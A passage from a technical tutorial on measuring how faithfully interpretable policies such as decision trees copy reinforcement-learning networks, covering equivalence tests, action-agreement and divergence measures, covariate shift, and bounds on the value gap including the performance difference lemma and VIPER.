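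With a margin of 5 points, the conclusion for LunarLander depends on whether the ± figures are standard errors or standard deviations. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.7. It includes zero and extends past the margin, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If they are standard deviations, the interval runs from 1.7 to 4.8, which is within the margin. The interpretable policy is then significantly better and also equivalent within 5 points. Both can be true because a real difference can be too small to matter.

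Keshari's Heist result was inconclusive. The networks' average reward was 0.27 below the random policy's. This difference was not significant, but an equivalence test did not show that the two were equivalent either. Keshari calls them "not distinguishable", which is more accurate than calling them equal. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot controllers, also allows for an inconclusive result, using a margin of three percentage points in the success rate.

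The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference in reward. In LunarLander, a five-point difference could come from firing the main engine for 17 more frames, which is harmless. It could also come from one more crash in every 40 landings, because a crash scores at least 200 points less than a safe landing. Anyone who can't accept that many extra crashes needs a smaller margin or a separate limit on crashes.

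One also has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards one can always find a margin that the data satisfy. For LunarLander, that margin would be 6.7 or 4.8 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which uses the same test on language models, treats margins chosen afterwards only as bounds, which rule out larger differences but do not establish equivalence.

A smaller margin needs many more runs. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, Knopov and Shvai's formula gives approximately

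n ≥ 8.6 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ δ²

runs per policy, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number. To show equivalence within 2 points in LunarLander, one would need about 8 runs if the printed figures are standard deviations and about 36 if they are standard errors. The formula is unreliable below five runs, so they recommend five as the minimum.

### When the interpretable policy earns more

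Someone who wants to replace the network needs only half of this test, because a higher return is welcome. They only need to check that the interpretable policy isn't worse by more than the margin. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017), a paper on clinical trials, calls this a non-inferiority test. In LunarLander, the interpretable policy passes easily with a margin of 5 points, because the lower end of the 90% interval is −0.2 on one reading of the ± figures and 1.7 on the other. Kenny and colleagues' claim that their wrapper "does not worsen performance" is also one-sided.

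When an interpretable policy is meant to explain a black-box policy, earning a higher return than the black-box policy counts as a mismatch. The clearest case is Pong, where the interpretable policy leads by 2.89 points, almost 5 standard errors even on the more cautious reading. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the wrapper sometimes generalises better than the network because it compares states with representative examples. That may be right, and it would be a reason to use the wrapper to play the game, but not to explain why the network loses points.

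Two policies can earn the same average return and still differ in ways that matter, even when one is meant to replace the other. For example, a network might always land safely in LunarLander and earn 215 points. A tree that earns 225 points when it lands, but crashes in one episode out of 20 and then earns only 25, also averages 215. The value gap is zero, and running more episodes will not change that. The spread of the returns or a count of crashes would reveal this difference. Neither would reveal a difference only in route, such as the delivery robot's choice between two corridors.

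Vamshi and Yang don't report action agreement, so their results can't rule out such differences. They don't intend the wrapper to be an exact copy, and write that its design avoids "completely mimicking" the network. They also tested the prototypes on 50 people, half of whom saw prototypes and half of whom saw no explanation. All of them judged whether a simulated car would drive safely in 20 situations. In the ten unfamiliar situations, where the car actually failed, those who had seen prototypes were less likely to overestimate its safety. This is better evidence than the returns that the prototypes are useful as explanations, but it concerns one task and a judgement about safety. The study didn't measure how often the wrapper and the original network would steer, brake or accelerate in the same way.

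## Comparing actions, and choosing the states to compare them on

A comparison of two policies' actions depends on the formula and the states used, and a poor choice of either can make a useless interpretable policy look faithful.

### Discrete actions

Action agreement is a natural measure for a task with a few distinct actions, such as CartPole, where the policy pushes the cart left or right. Some papers report its complement, the disagreement rate, the share of states where the two policies choose different actions.

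Exact agreement is harsh when there are hundreds of actions and several are about equally good. Suppose a network gives one action a probability of 31% and another 30%. A tree that chooses the second action counts as wrong, although the network itself would take that action almost as often. Top-k agreement is more lenient:

top-k agreement = (number of states in D where the interpretable policy's action is among the reference policy's k most probable actions) ÷ (number of states in D).

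With k = 1, this is ordinary agreement with the network's most probable action. Some researchers reverse the definition and check whether that action is among the k actions the tree ranks highest, so a score should come with its definition.

Top-k agreement can also be too lenient. With only two actions, every policy has a top-2 agreement of 100%. With more actions, top-3 agreement counts the network's third choice as a full match even if the network almost never takes it. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026), a paper on language models, addresses a similar flaw in counting how many likely next words two models share. It weights each shared word by the probability the teacher model gives it. A tree that chooses one action per state could likewise be scored by the network's probability for that action. If the network's top three actions have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, choosing the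 third would score 0.04 instead of 1.

### Continuous actions

For motor torques, steering angles and other continuous actions, the usual measures are

mean squared error = the average over D of (interpretable policy's action − reference policy's action)²,

mean absolute error = the average over D of the same difference without its sign.

Squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose one tree's torque is off by 0.1 in each of 100 states, while another's is off by 1 in one state and exact in the rest. The mean squared error is 0.01 for both, but the mean absolute error is 0.1 for the first tree and 0.01 for the second, which makes the second look much better. Squared error is the safer choice if one large error could wreck the machine.

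When an action has several parts, each part needs its own scale. A car might have a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees and a throttle between 0 and 1. A steering error of 3 degrees adds 9 to the squared error, while a throttle error of 0.5, half the full range, adds only 0.25. Dividing each error by its range before squaring gives 0.0025 for the steering and 0.25 for the throttle, which reflects much better how far off each one is. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues scale their errors by the output range to compare different tasks. Reporting each part separately also helps, because an average can hide a part that the tree copies badly.

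A policy can have a low squared error and still choose a bad action. Suppose a network avoids an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left in half of the states that reach a certain leaf and 20 degrees right in the other half. A leaf that always steers left has a mean squared error of 800. A leaf that drives straight ahead has an error of only 400 but hits the obstacle. Looking at individual states as well as the mean helps catch such cases, because the average of two good actions need not be a good action.

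### Stochastic policies

If the policies are stochastic, comparing sampled actions makes them look less alike than they are. Suppose the reference policy pushes right with a probability of 80% and left with 20%. An exact copy that draws its own random actions would match it only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. It is better to compare the probabilities themselves. With p(a) for the reference policy's probability of action a and q(a) for the interpretable policy's, the two common measures in a single state are

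total variation = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

KL divergence = Σ p(a) log(p(a) ÷ q(a)),

where the sums run over all actions. One then averages over the states in D. Both measures are 0 for an exact copy.

If the interpretable policy pushes right with 60% probability, the total variation is 0.2 and the KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.09. Pushing right is still the most probable action under both policies, so agreement on the most probable action is 100% and does not reflect the difference.

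Total variation is never above 1, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit. A tree that always pushes right has a total variation of 0.2 from the reference policy but an infinite KL divergence, because it gives zero probability to an action that the reference policy sometimes takes. Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL divergence, which is 0.22 here. Total variation and reverse KL divergence are therefore more useful than ordinary KL divergence for comparing a deterministic tree with a stochastic network.

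### Correcting for a dominant action

Suppose that in 1,000 test states a network tells a car to cruise 900 times and to brake 100 times. A policy that always cruises agrees with the network in 90% of these states without using any information about the road. Here is how it compares with a tree that matches the network in 850 of the cruising states and 50 of the braking states:

| Measure | Always cruise | Tree |
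|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Recall for cruising | 100% | 94.4% |
| Recall for braking | 0% | 50% |
| Average recall | 50% | 72.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

The recall for an action is how often the interpretable policy takes that action in the states where the reference policy takes it. The first policy's recall for braking is zero, which makes it easy to see that the policy never brakes.

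Cohen's kappa summarises the correction in one number:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two policies would agree if each kept its overall share of every action but chose without regard to the state. It is the sum, over all actions, of the product of the two policies' shares. Like the black-box policy, the tree cruises in 900 states and brakes in 100, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The constant policy's chance agreement is 0.9, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

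Kappa depends on how common each action is, so comparing it between tasks or sets of states is risky. A tree with 90% recall for both actions has a kappa of 0.80 if the network brakes in half of the states, but only 0.14 if it brakes in 1% of them, because most of the tree's braking is then false alarms. Reporting the recalls alongside kappa lets readers see why the kappas differ.

A reader needs to know at least what a constant policy would score. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) compared two separately trained CartPole networks on 10,000 states, half from each network's own runs. The networks chose the same action in 51.38% of the states. Always guessing the more common action in each half would have been right in 51.32%. Liu had also turned each network's behaviour during training into rules for coarse groups of states, and the two sets of rules gave the same action for all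 77 groups they shared. Liu attributes this match to the coarse grouping. Comparing two sets of rules therefore cannot replace comparing actions in individual states.

More elaborate scores can have the same problem. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to evaluate models that predict doctors' treatment decisions. The models scored about 0.95 with all decisions pooled. With equal weight for each treatment, including the rare ones, the paper reports only that they scored above 0.75. It notes that an uneven mix of treatments can inflate the pooled figure.

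For continuous actions, the corresponding baseline is a policy that always outputs the reference policy's average action. This baseline has an R² of 0, where R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the reference policy's actions. A network that holds a pole nearly still presumably uses torques close to zero most of the time, so a policy that never applied torque could have a small squared error but an R² of about 0. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses both mean squared error and R². R² is also stricter than correlation, because a tree that always applied half of the network's torque would correlate perfectly with it but have an R² of only 0.75 if the torques average zero.

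### Agreement and control in a simulated power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) shows how much these corrections can matter on a simulated power grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a network to prevent blackouts by changing how the parts of the grid connect. The grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and the network chooses among 219 actions. They distilled the network into a decision tree with 100 leaves and into a random forest of 100 trees with about 950 leaves each.

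For the training data, they kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. In each of these states they drew three actions at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with three different labels. They then measured agreement with the network's most probable action:

| Agreement with the network | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
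| Top-3 | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Top-5 | 99.9% | 94.7% |

The forest did worse even though it can represent much more complicated policies. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that it blended the contradictory labels, while the small tree predicted the most common ones.

The tree's 78.3% agreement with the network is less impressive than it looks for a choice among 219 actions, because a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses action 147, which reconfigures one substation. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report the score of a constant policy, but we can calculate a minimum by assuming that the leaf covers the same share of the test states. Even if all the disagreements, which make up 21.7% of those states, occurred in this leaf, a policy that always chose action 147 would agree with the network in 89.6 − 21.7 = 67.9% of the states.

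A policy that always chose action 147 would therefore agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time, which is better than the forest and at most about ten points worse than the tree. On the same assumption, the tree's kappa can't be higher than about 0.45. The top-3 score is no more reassuring. If it measures how often the tree's action was among the network's first three, as seems likely, always choosing action 147 would score at least 89.5%.

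So the tree's agreement is mediocre once we allow for the dominant action. Its performance as a controller was excellent, however. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran each controller for 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks:

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821.5 | 1,584.4 | 3 |
| Network | 4,529.9 | 3,883.7 | 37 |
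| Tree | 5,584.0 | 4,728.0 | 59 |
| Forest | 5,580.6 | 4,728.0 | 59 |

The tree and the forest earned nearly identical rewards, although their top-1 agreement differed by 15 points. They may well have acted alike in most states that came up during live control, and differed mainly in test states that were rare or where the choice of action mattered little.

The tree and the forest also did much better than the network. One possible reason, according to Dmitruka and Freivalds, is that the network sometimes drew a poor action at random, while the tree and the forest always took their preferred action. If so, the agreement scores and the rewards describe different versions of the network, because the agreement scores use its most probable action and the rewards come from runs in which it sampled its actions. Testing the network when it always takes its most probable action would show how much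 of the improvement is due to distillation.

The network and the tree also differed in ways that neither score captures. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the inputs to see which ones most affected each policy. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the parts of the grid were connected. In one episode, the tree also briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit, which the simulator allows but a real operator might not.

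### Which states to use

The agreement scores for the power grid describe only stressed states, because Dmitruka and Freivalds left out the quiet ones. Formulas for agreement rarely settle this choice. Qian and colleagues, for example, define their score as an average over a set of states S, and the formula works equally well for any set. Bewley distinguishes three possibilities:

- the states that the reference policy visits when it is in control
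- the states that the interpretable policy visits when it is in control
- states selected for a reason, such as a strong influence on the return.

The states the reference policy visits are the usual choice for an explanation, because they show how well the interpretable policy describes what the reference policy does in practice. The states the interpretable policy visits are more useful for finding out why it fails as a replacement. Collecting them means running the interpretable policy, and labeling them, as in DAgger, means querying the reference policy for its action in each one, so this can't be done with only recordings of the reference policy.

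Confusing the two sets of states can invalidate a conclusion. VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, fits a tree to states that the tree visits. Bewley reads their later proofs about the tree as claims about the original network, and doubts those claims because the tree may imitate the network poorly in states that only the network visits.

### A driver on a 100-step road

An example shows how different the first two scores can be. A reference policy drives along a road for 100 steps and never leaves it. The interpretable policy has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that takes it off the road. The reference policy would steer back from there, but the interpretable policy never does, so it stays off the road and disagrees with the reference policy at every later step.

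The reference policy's states are all on the road, and agreement there is 99%. On the interpretable policy's own states, the two agree at step t only if there has been no error up to and including that step, which has a probability of 0.99^t. The average over the whole road is

(0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.628,

or about 62.8%. Only 36.6% of the drives are free of errors. The longer the road, the further the two scores move apart:

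| Length of the road | Agreement on the reference policy's states | Agreement on the interpretable policy's own states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 99% | 94.7% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 62.8% |
| 1,000 steps | 99% | 9.9% |

Ross and colleagues show that, in general, a policy that errs at rate e on the reference policy's states can make as many as T²e errors in T steps on its own. For the 100-step road, this limit is 100 errors, which is no lower than the number of steps, and the expected number of errors is about 37. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit would be 10 and the expected number about 5, compared with 0.1 errors on the reference policy's states.

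Agreement is lower on the interpretable policy's own states because the policy fails to recover after leaving the road. If it copied the recovery as reliably as it copies ordinary driving, agreement would be 99% on those states too. If it always needed five steps to get back, agreement on a very long road would be about 94%. None of these figures measures lost reward, which depends on the penalty for each step off the road.

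### Measuring covariate shift

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, measured agreement on both sets of states in a first-person shooting game. Their setting reverses the usual roles, since the reference policy is a hand-written script that receives the enemies' exact positions, and the policy that imitates it is a small neural network that takes short descriptions of the scene as input. Covariate shift works the same way whichever policy is interpretable.

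The network agreed with the script in 98.4% of decisions on the script's states and 88.8% on its own states, so its error rate was about seven times as high on its own states. These figures exclude decisions made without ammunition. The script ignores ammunition and keeps trying to fire after running out, which has no effect in the game. Between 44% and 51% of all decisions with an enemy in view were made without ammunition, so including them could have changed the scores a lot.

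Nearly half of the descriptions the network encountered in its own games were absent from its training data, compared with 8% in held-out games played by the script. Most of its errors were turns in the wrong direction, which presumably led it to more unfamiliar scenes. Shin and colleagues then used DAgger to retrain the network on states from its own games. In a separate test with artificial delays, the original network disagreed with the script on 22.7% of its decisions and the retrained one on 14.9%.

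More training on the reference policy's recordings may not solve the problem and can make it worse. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) tracks the reverse KL divergence between a small language model and its teacher on programming tasks, in situations the small model reached itself. When the small model learned only from the teacher's recordings, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger-style methods, it stayed close to 0.10 after the initial fall. A test on the teacher's recordings might well have missed the rise.

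Low agreement on the interpretable policy's own states is not always a fault, though, because the reference policy may be unreliable in states it does not normally visit. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple navigation task in which the teacher and the student are first trained to reach different targets. The teacher's guidance is reliable near its own path but becomes noisier further away. A tree that has strayed that far might do better by acting differently from the network.

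High agreement can be equally uninformative. If a robot gets stuck against a wall and both policies keep pushing it forward, agreement on the states it visits will approach 100%.

### Selecting critical states

An average over thousands of routine states can hide errors in a few important ones. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, therefore also tested their interpretable policy on what they call flip points, where the reference policy takes a different action from the one it took a step earlier. Their method imitates networks that play video games, and explains each action by comparing the current scene with a small number of typical scenes. For each game they measured agreement on 10,000 ordinary test states and 10,000 flip points:

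| Game | Ordinary test states | Flip points |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% |
| Super Mario Bros., level 1-1 | 93% | 94% |
| Super Mario Bros., level 8-3 | 95% | 89% |

Agreement was lower at the flip points in three of the four games. In Pong, the disagreement rate rose from 5% to 16%. Flip points are a demanding test because predicting that the network will repeat its last action always fails there. If a network changes its action every tenth step, that same prediction is right 90% of the time across all steps.

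However, a flip point isn't necessarily important. A network might switch between two harmless actions, or make a fatal mistake by continuing with the same action. Q-values are a more direct way to find states where the choice of action matters. Researchers should settle on any rule for selecting states before they know where the policies disagree. Otherwise, they could choose states that raise or lower the score.

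Another option is to give rarely visited regions more weight. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do this when they collect training data, because a controller may spend most of its time in a few regions, such as those near its starting position. They group similar states into clusters, pick each cluster with equal probability, and add a little random noise to its centre. A score on states chosen this way would measure how well a tree copies the network across the range of situations, but not how often the tree would be wrong in normal use.

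### Occupancy measures

Agreement compares the actions that two policies choose, but not where those actions lead. The delivery robot, for example, can reach its goal through either of two corridors. Suppose a trip has ten steps: two on the way to the fork, one at the fork and seven in a corridor. The network turns left and the tree turns right, but both would drive straight ahead in either corridor. Agreement is then 90% on both the network's states and the tree's, even though the two policies take the robot down different corridors for seven of the ten steps.

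An occupancy measure reveals the difference. It records how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a | s),

where d(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in that state. In the example, the two policies share only the first two steps, so the total variation between their occupancy measures is 0.8.

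Bewley mentions another way to compare occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, one averages the two measures, takes the KL divergence of each from this average, and averages the two results. Unlike the plain KL divergence, it stays finite when one policy does things the other never does. With base-2 logarithms, it is also 0.8 for the two robots.

Two policies with exactly the same occupancy measure behave identically in every state they visit, so they have full agreement on those states and the same return. Bewley warns that one can't rely on this when the match is only approximate. A small tree usually can't copy a network exactly, and a change that brings its occupancy measure closer to the network's might lower its agreement or its return. Occupancy measures are also harder to estimate than agreement. With continuous states, a policy almost never visits the same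 state twice, so one has to group similar states, and the result depends on the grouping.

### Comparing two separate runs

Bewley calls it misleading to compare two policies by running them separately and plotting their actions over time. Small differences soon take the policies into different states, and from then on the plot compares their reactions to different situations. Nageshrao, Costa and Filev made a comparison of this kind in 2019. They trained a network to follow another car, approximated it with a set of if-then rules, and judged the rules by how similar the two policies' outputs looked at each moment.

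The plot can make identical policies look completely different. Suppose a CartPole policy balances the pole by alternating between left and right pushes. If one run begins with a left push and another with a right push, the actions are opposite at every step, although the same policy controls both runs.

It can also make different policies look identical. Suppose a network keeps a gap of 20 metres to the car in front, while the rules keep a gap of 30. While the car in front drives at a constant speed, both policies hold that speed, so their curves coincide. If both were 25 metres behind, the network would accelerate and the rules would brake.

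The remedy is to take the states from one run and give each of them to both policies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* includes a plot that does this, comparing the torques of a network and a tree in the same recorded states. A second plot shows each policy's torque over time in its own run, and the paper labels both plots properly. In the second plot, the tree's torque switches direction much more rapidly than the network's, which could wear out a real motor. Separate runs are appropriate here because the rapid switching is a feature of the whole run.

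### Splitting the data by episode

Test states should come from episodes that contributed no training data. Consecutive states are often nearly identical, as Ragodos and colleagues point out for video games. If we shuffle all the recorded states and set some aside for testing, most of the test states will have close neighbours in the training data, and a large tree can score well by memorising those neighbours. The power-grid data contain every state three times, so a careless split could put copies of the same state in both the training and test sets.

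Episodes run with different random seeds can be identical. Shin and colleagues ran their script with 200 seeds, but 98 of the seeds produced the same game, so they counted only 103 distinct games. Anyone who splits data by seed should check for duplicates first.

Similar states also make a score less precise than the size of the test set suggests. Farooq and Iqbal used 20,000 held-out pairs, for example, but at about 100 pairs per episode, this is only about 200 episodes' worth of data. If each of n states comes from an episode with m states, and the correlation between errors in the same episode is r, the test is about as precise as one with

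n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent states. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20,000 pairs would be worth about 1,800 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 3.3 times as large as with 20,000 independent pairs.

Calculating the interval by resampling whole episodes avoids the need to estimate this correlation. Liu did this for the two CartPole networks and got a 95% interval of 50.5% to 52.3%, practically the same as the 50.4% to 52.4% from treating all 10,000 states as independent. Resampling episodes would matter far more for a policy like the driver on the 100-step road, because nearly all its errors come from the drives in which it has left the road.

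## How differences in action turn into lost reward

Action agreement limits how much reward an interpretable policy can lose, but the limit is loose and gets looser as episodes get longer. Finding the exact loss also requires knowing how much reward each differing action loses.

### The first disagreement

Suppose a network and a tree drive along the same road, from the same starting state and with the same random events. Until their actions first differ, they pass through the same states and collect the same rewards, so an episode without any disagreement has the same return under both policies.

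For deterministic policies, this leads to a limit on the value gap:

1. Let e be the disagreement rate on the reference policy's states. An episode of T steps then contains Te disagreements on average.
2. The chance that an episode contains at least one disagreement is therefore at most Te.
3. If every reward is between 0 and 1, returns are between 0 and T, so an episode with a disagreement can lose at most T points.

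Multiplying the chance by the largest possible loss gives

value gap ≤ Te × T = T²e.

Ross and colleagues state this bound, which they take from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. It holds even if the reference policy is bad at the task, and it holds for any form of interpretable policy. By the same argument, the tree can't outscore the network by more than T²e points.

In practice, this bound is often too loose to be useful. No policy can lose more than T points, so T²e is informative only if e is below 1/T. In CartPole, with 500 steps, agreement must exceed 99.8% for the bound to be informative, and must reach 99.998% to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have 97.9% agreement in episodes of about 100 steps, where agreement would have to exceed about 99%.

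Still, nobody can improve the bound without further information, because the loss depends on when the disagreements happen. Take a 100-step road with one point for each step that ends on the road, and a tree that never gets back after an error. If it disagrees with the network in 0.1% of the network's states, the gap could be any of these:

| When the disagreements happen | Value gap |
|---|---|
| All at the first step | 10 points |
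| Spread evenly over the drive | 4.9 points |
| All at the last step | 0.1 points |

In the first row, the tree leaves the road immediately in 10% of drives and loses all 100 points each time, so the gap is exactly T²e. In the last row, it makes just as many errors but loses only one point for each.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

A small change makes the bound tighter. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work with the share of episodes that contain any disagreement. If returns are between 0 and R, then

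value gap ≤ R × share of episodes with at least one disagreement.

This share is the same whichever policy is in control, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. Covariate shift begins only after that point, so recordings of the reference policy are enough to estimate the share.

The episode count helps most when disagreements cluster. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network in 1% of the states from 100 recorded drives of 100 steps each, and all 100 disagreements come from two of the drives. The step-based bound allows a gap of 100 points, while the episode-based bound allows only 2. (With so few drives, the 2% is itself uncertain.)

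We can also use the inequality to calculate a minimum rate of disagreement from the difference in return. Ringer and Tokic's CartPole tree had a mean return 12 points below the network's, out of a possible 500. If the measured means equal the true expected returns, the tree must disagree with the network in at least 12 ÷ 500 = 2.4% of episodes.

For stochastic policies and discounted returns, Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, reach a similar result. They first show that different action probabilities lead to different states, then that different states and actions lead to different rewards, and obtain

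|value gap| ≤ 2r ÷ (1 − γ)² × average total variation on the reference policy's states,

where r is the largest absolute reward. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T, and it equals 100 if γ is 0.99. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), the same researchers replace total variation with the KL divergence. If its average is ε, the gap is at most 2√2 × r√ε ÷ (1 − γ)². They also give an example in which the squared term is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, guaranteeing a gap of one point would take an average KL divergence of about 0.000000001, which I doubt any readable policy achieves on a hard task.

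### Three drivers with the same agreement

The driver on the 100-step road agrees with the reference policy in 99% of the reference policy's states. The reference policy earns 100 points. What the interpretable policy earns depends on what follows an error:

| After an error | Agreement on the reference policy's states | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The car never gets back on the road | 99% | 62.8 |
| The car gets back at the next step | 99% | 99 |
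| Nothing happens, because both actions have the same effect | 99% | 100 |

In the first case, the driver earns a point for each step until it first disagrees with the reference policy in a state it visits, which gives 62.8 points on average. In the second case, the driver has a 1% chance of losing the point at each step, and losing it doesn't affect later steps. In the third case, the driver might steer a fraction of a degree differently and stay in the same lane.

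On a road of 1,000 steps, the first driver would earn 99 points and the second 990. An evaluator with only recordings of the reference policy couldn't tell the three drivers apart, because the recordings contain no states off the road.

### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula for the value gap does exist. In episodes that the interpretable policy controls, let s_t be the state at step t and a_t the action it takes there. Let V and Q be the reference policy's value and Q-value with the remaining steps. Then, without discounting,

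value gap = the sum, over t = 1 to T, of the average of V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t).

Each term is the reward lost when the interpretable policy chooses one action and the reference policy chooses every action after it. This decomposition is the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

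To prove this, let H_t be the expected return when the interpretable policy controls the first t steps and the reference policy controls the rest, so H₀ is the reference policy's return and H_T is the interpretable policy's. The interpretable policy controls the first t − 1 steps in both H_{t−1} and H_t, so the states at step t and the rewards before it have the same distribution in both. From there, the expected return is V(s_t) if the reference policy takes over at step t, and Q(s_t, a_t) if the interpretable policy chooses a_t first. H_{t−1} − H_t is therefore the average of V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t). Adding these differences for all T steps cancels every H except H₀ and H_T, which leaves the value gap, H₀ − H_T.

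The lemma holds for any two policies on the same task, whether or not the reference policy is optimal. A term is negative where the interpretable policy chooses a better action than the reference policy would. It requires exact values, and the states must come from the interpretable policy's own episodes.

In the road example, the estimated reward gap depends heavily on which states are used to count disagreements. An error loses one point if the reference policy takes over afterwards, because it steers straight back. The driver who never gets back disagrees with the reference policy again at every later step and loses another point each time. This driver averages 37.2 disagreements per drive on its own states, so the lemma correctly gives a gap of 37.2 points. Counting disagreements on the reference policy's states instead would give a gap of only 1 point, because there the driver averages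 one disagreement per drive, at one point each.

The lemma can also be applied to the reference policy's states by swapping the roles of the two policies and using the interpretable policy's Q-values. If the interpretable policy controls the rest of the drive, an error lowers the reward by 37.2 points on average. With one such error per drive, the loss per drive is again 37.2 points.

Ross and colleagues use the same handover argument to replace the quadratic bound. If no disagreement costs more than u points when the reference policy takes over, and e′ is the disagreement rate on the interpretable policy's own states, then

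value gap ≤ u × T × e′.

On this road u is 1 and e′ is 37.2%, so the bound is exact. If an error sent the car over a cliff, the reference policy couldn't recover, and u would be 100. The bound therefore improves on the quadratic one mainly in tasks where the reference policy can recover from a mistake quickly.

### How VIPER weights its training states

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER with the lemma in mind. Ideally, VIPER would choose the tree with the smallest average of V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the tree's action. That is hard to minimise directly, so it gives each state a weight based on the worst possible action:

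weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q-value of any action in s.

In the earlier CartPole example, the state with Q-values of 200 and 6 has a weight of 194, and the state where both actions are equally good has a weight of 0.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the reference policy for a number of episodes and record the states.
2. Label each state with the reference policy's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
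3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART.
5. Run the new tree for more episodes, record the states it visits, and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best.

Without step 3, this would be DAgger. The resampling lets an ordinary tree-fitting program account for the weights. A state with a weight of 194 appears 97 times as often as one with a weight of 2, and a state with a weight of 0 never appears.

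Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor-like task to show that counting disagreements can rank policies wrongly. In a version with 30 time steps, a door near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The reference policy walks left and goes through the door. One simple policy always walks left, so it passes the door and earns nothing. Another always walks right and earns 29.5.

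| Policy | Agreement on its own states | Return | Sum of V − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 90% | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 10% | 29.5 | 0.5 |

Most of the steps to the right lose no reward under the lemma, because the reference policy would still have time to turn round and reach the door. Only the last step, which commits to the smaller reward, loses half a point.

In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on critical states. They also prove that the value gap is small if the policy is accurate in those states, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

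VIPER's weights treat all wrong actions in a state alike. Suppose a network brakes gently behind a slow car, where coasting would lose 1 point of reward and accelerating would lose 100. The state gets a weight of 100, the loss from the worst action, so a tree that coasts there gets the same penalty as one that accelerates. VIPER may therefore use splits on states where only an absurd action would do much harm.

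Computing the weights also requires Q-values, but many networks provide only action probabilities. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. If V is the Q-value of the preferred action, a state where the network pushes right with a probability of 99.9% gets a weight of 6.9, and one where it does so with a probability of 60% gets 0.4. These weights measure the network's confidence, not how much reward a mistake would lose. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) compared Q-values with action probabilities for finding states where the action matters, and found Q-values more reliable. Probabilities may mislead if, for instance, a network trained to keep its actions varied learns to exploit the way a simulator cuts off extreme actions.

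### Q-weighted disagreement

The lemma suggests a measure between action agreement and the value gap, which we can call Q-weighted disagreement:

Q-weighted disagreement = the average over D of V(s) − Q(s, a),

where a is the interpretable policy's action in s, and V and Q belong to the reference policy. It is the average advantage from Dispoto and colleagues' objective with the sign reversed.

Suppose we compare two CartPole trees with a network on 1,000 states. The first tree chooses a different action from the network in 50 states but loses no reward in any of them, so its agreement is 95% and its Q-weighted disagreement is 0. The second tree chooses a different action in only one state but loses 194 points there, so its agreement is 99.9% and its Q-weighted disagreement is 0.194 points per step.

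If D contains every state from the interpretable policy's own episodes, adding up the Q-value losses in each episode and averaging over episodes gives the value gap. Running both policies is an easier way to measure the gap, but Q-weighted disagreement also splits it among individual states. For example, adding up the losses at each leaf of a tree may show that a single leaf causes most of the gap, and that leaf can then be split further or corrected by hand.

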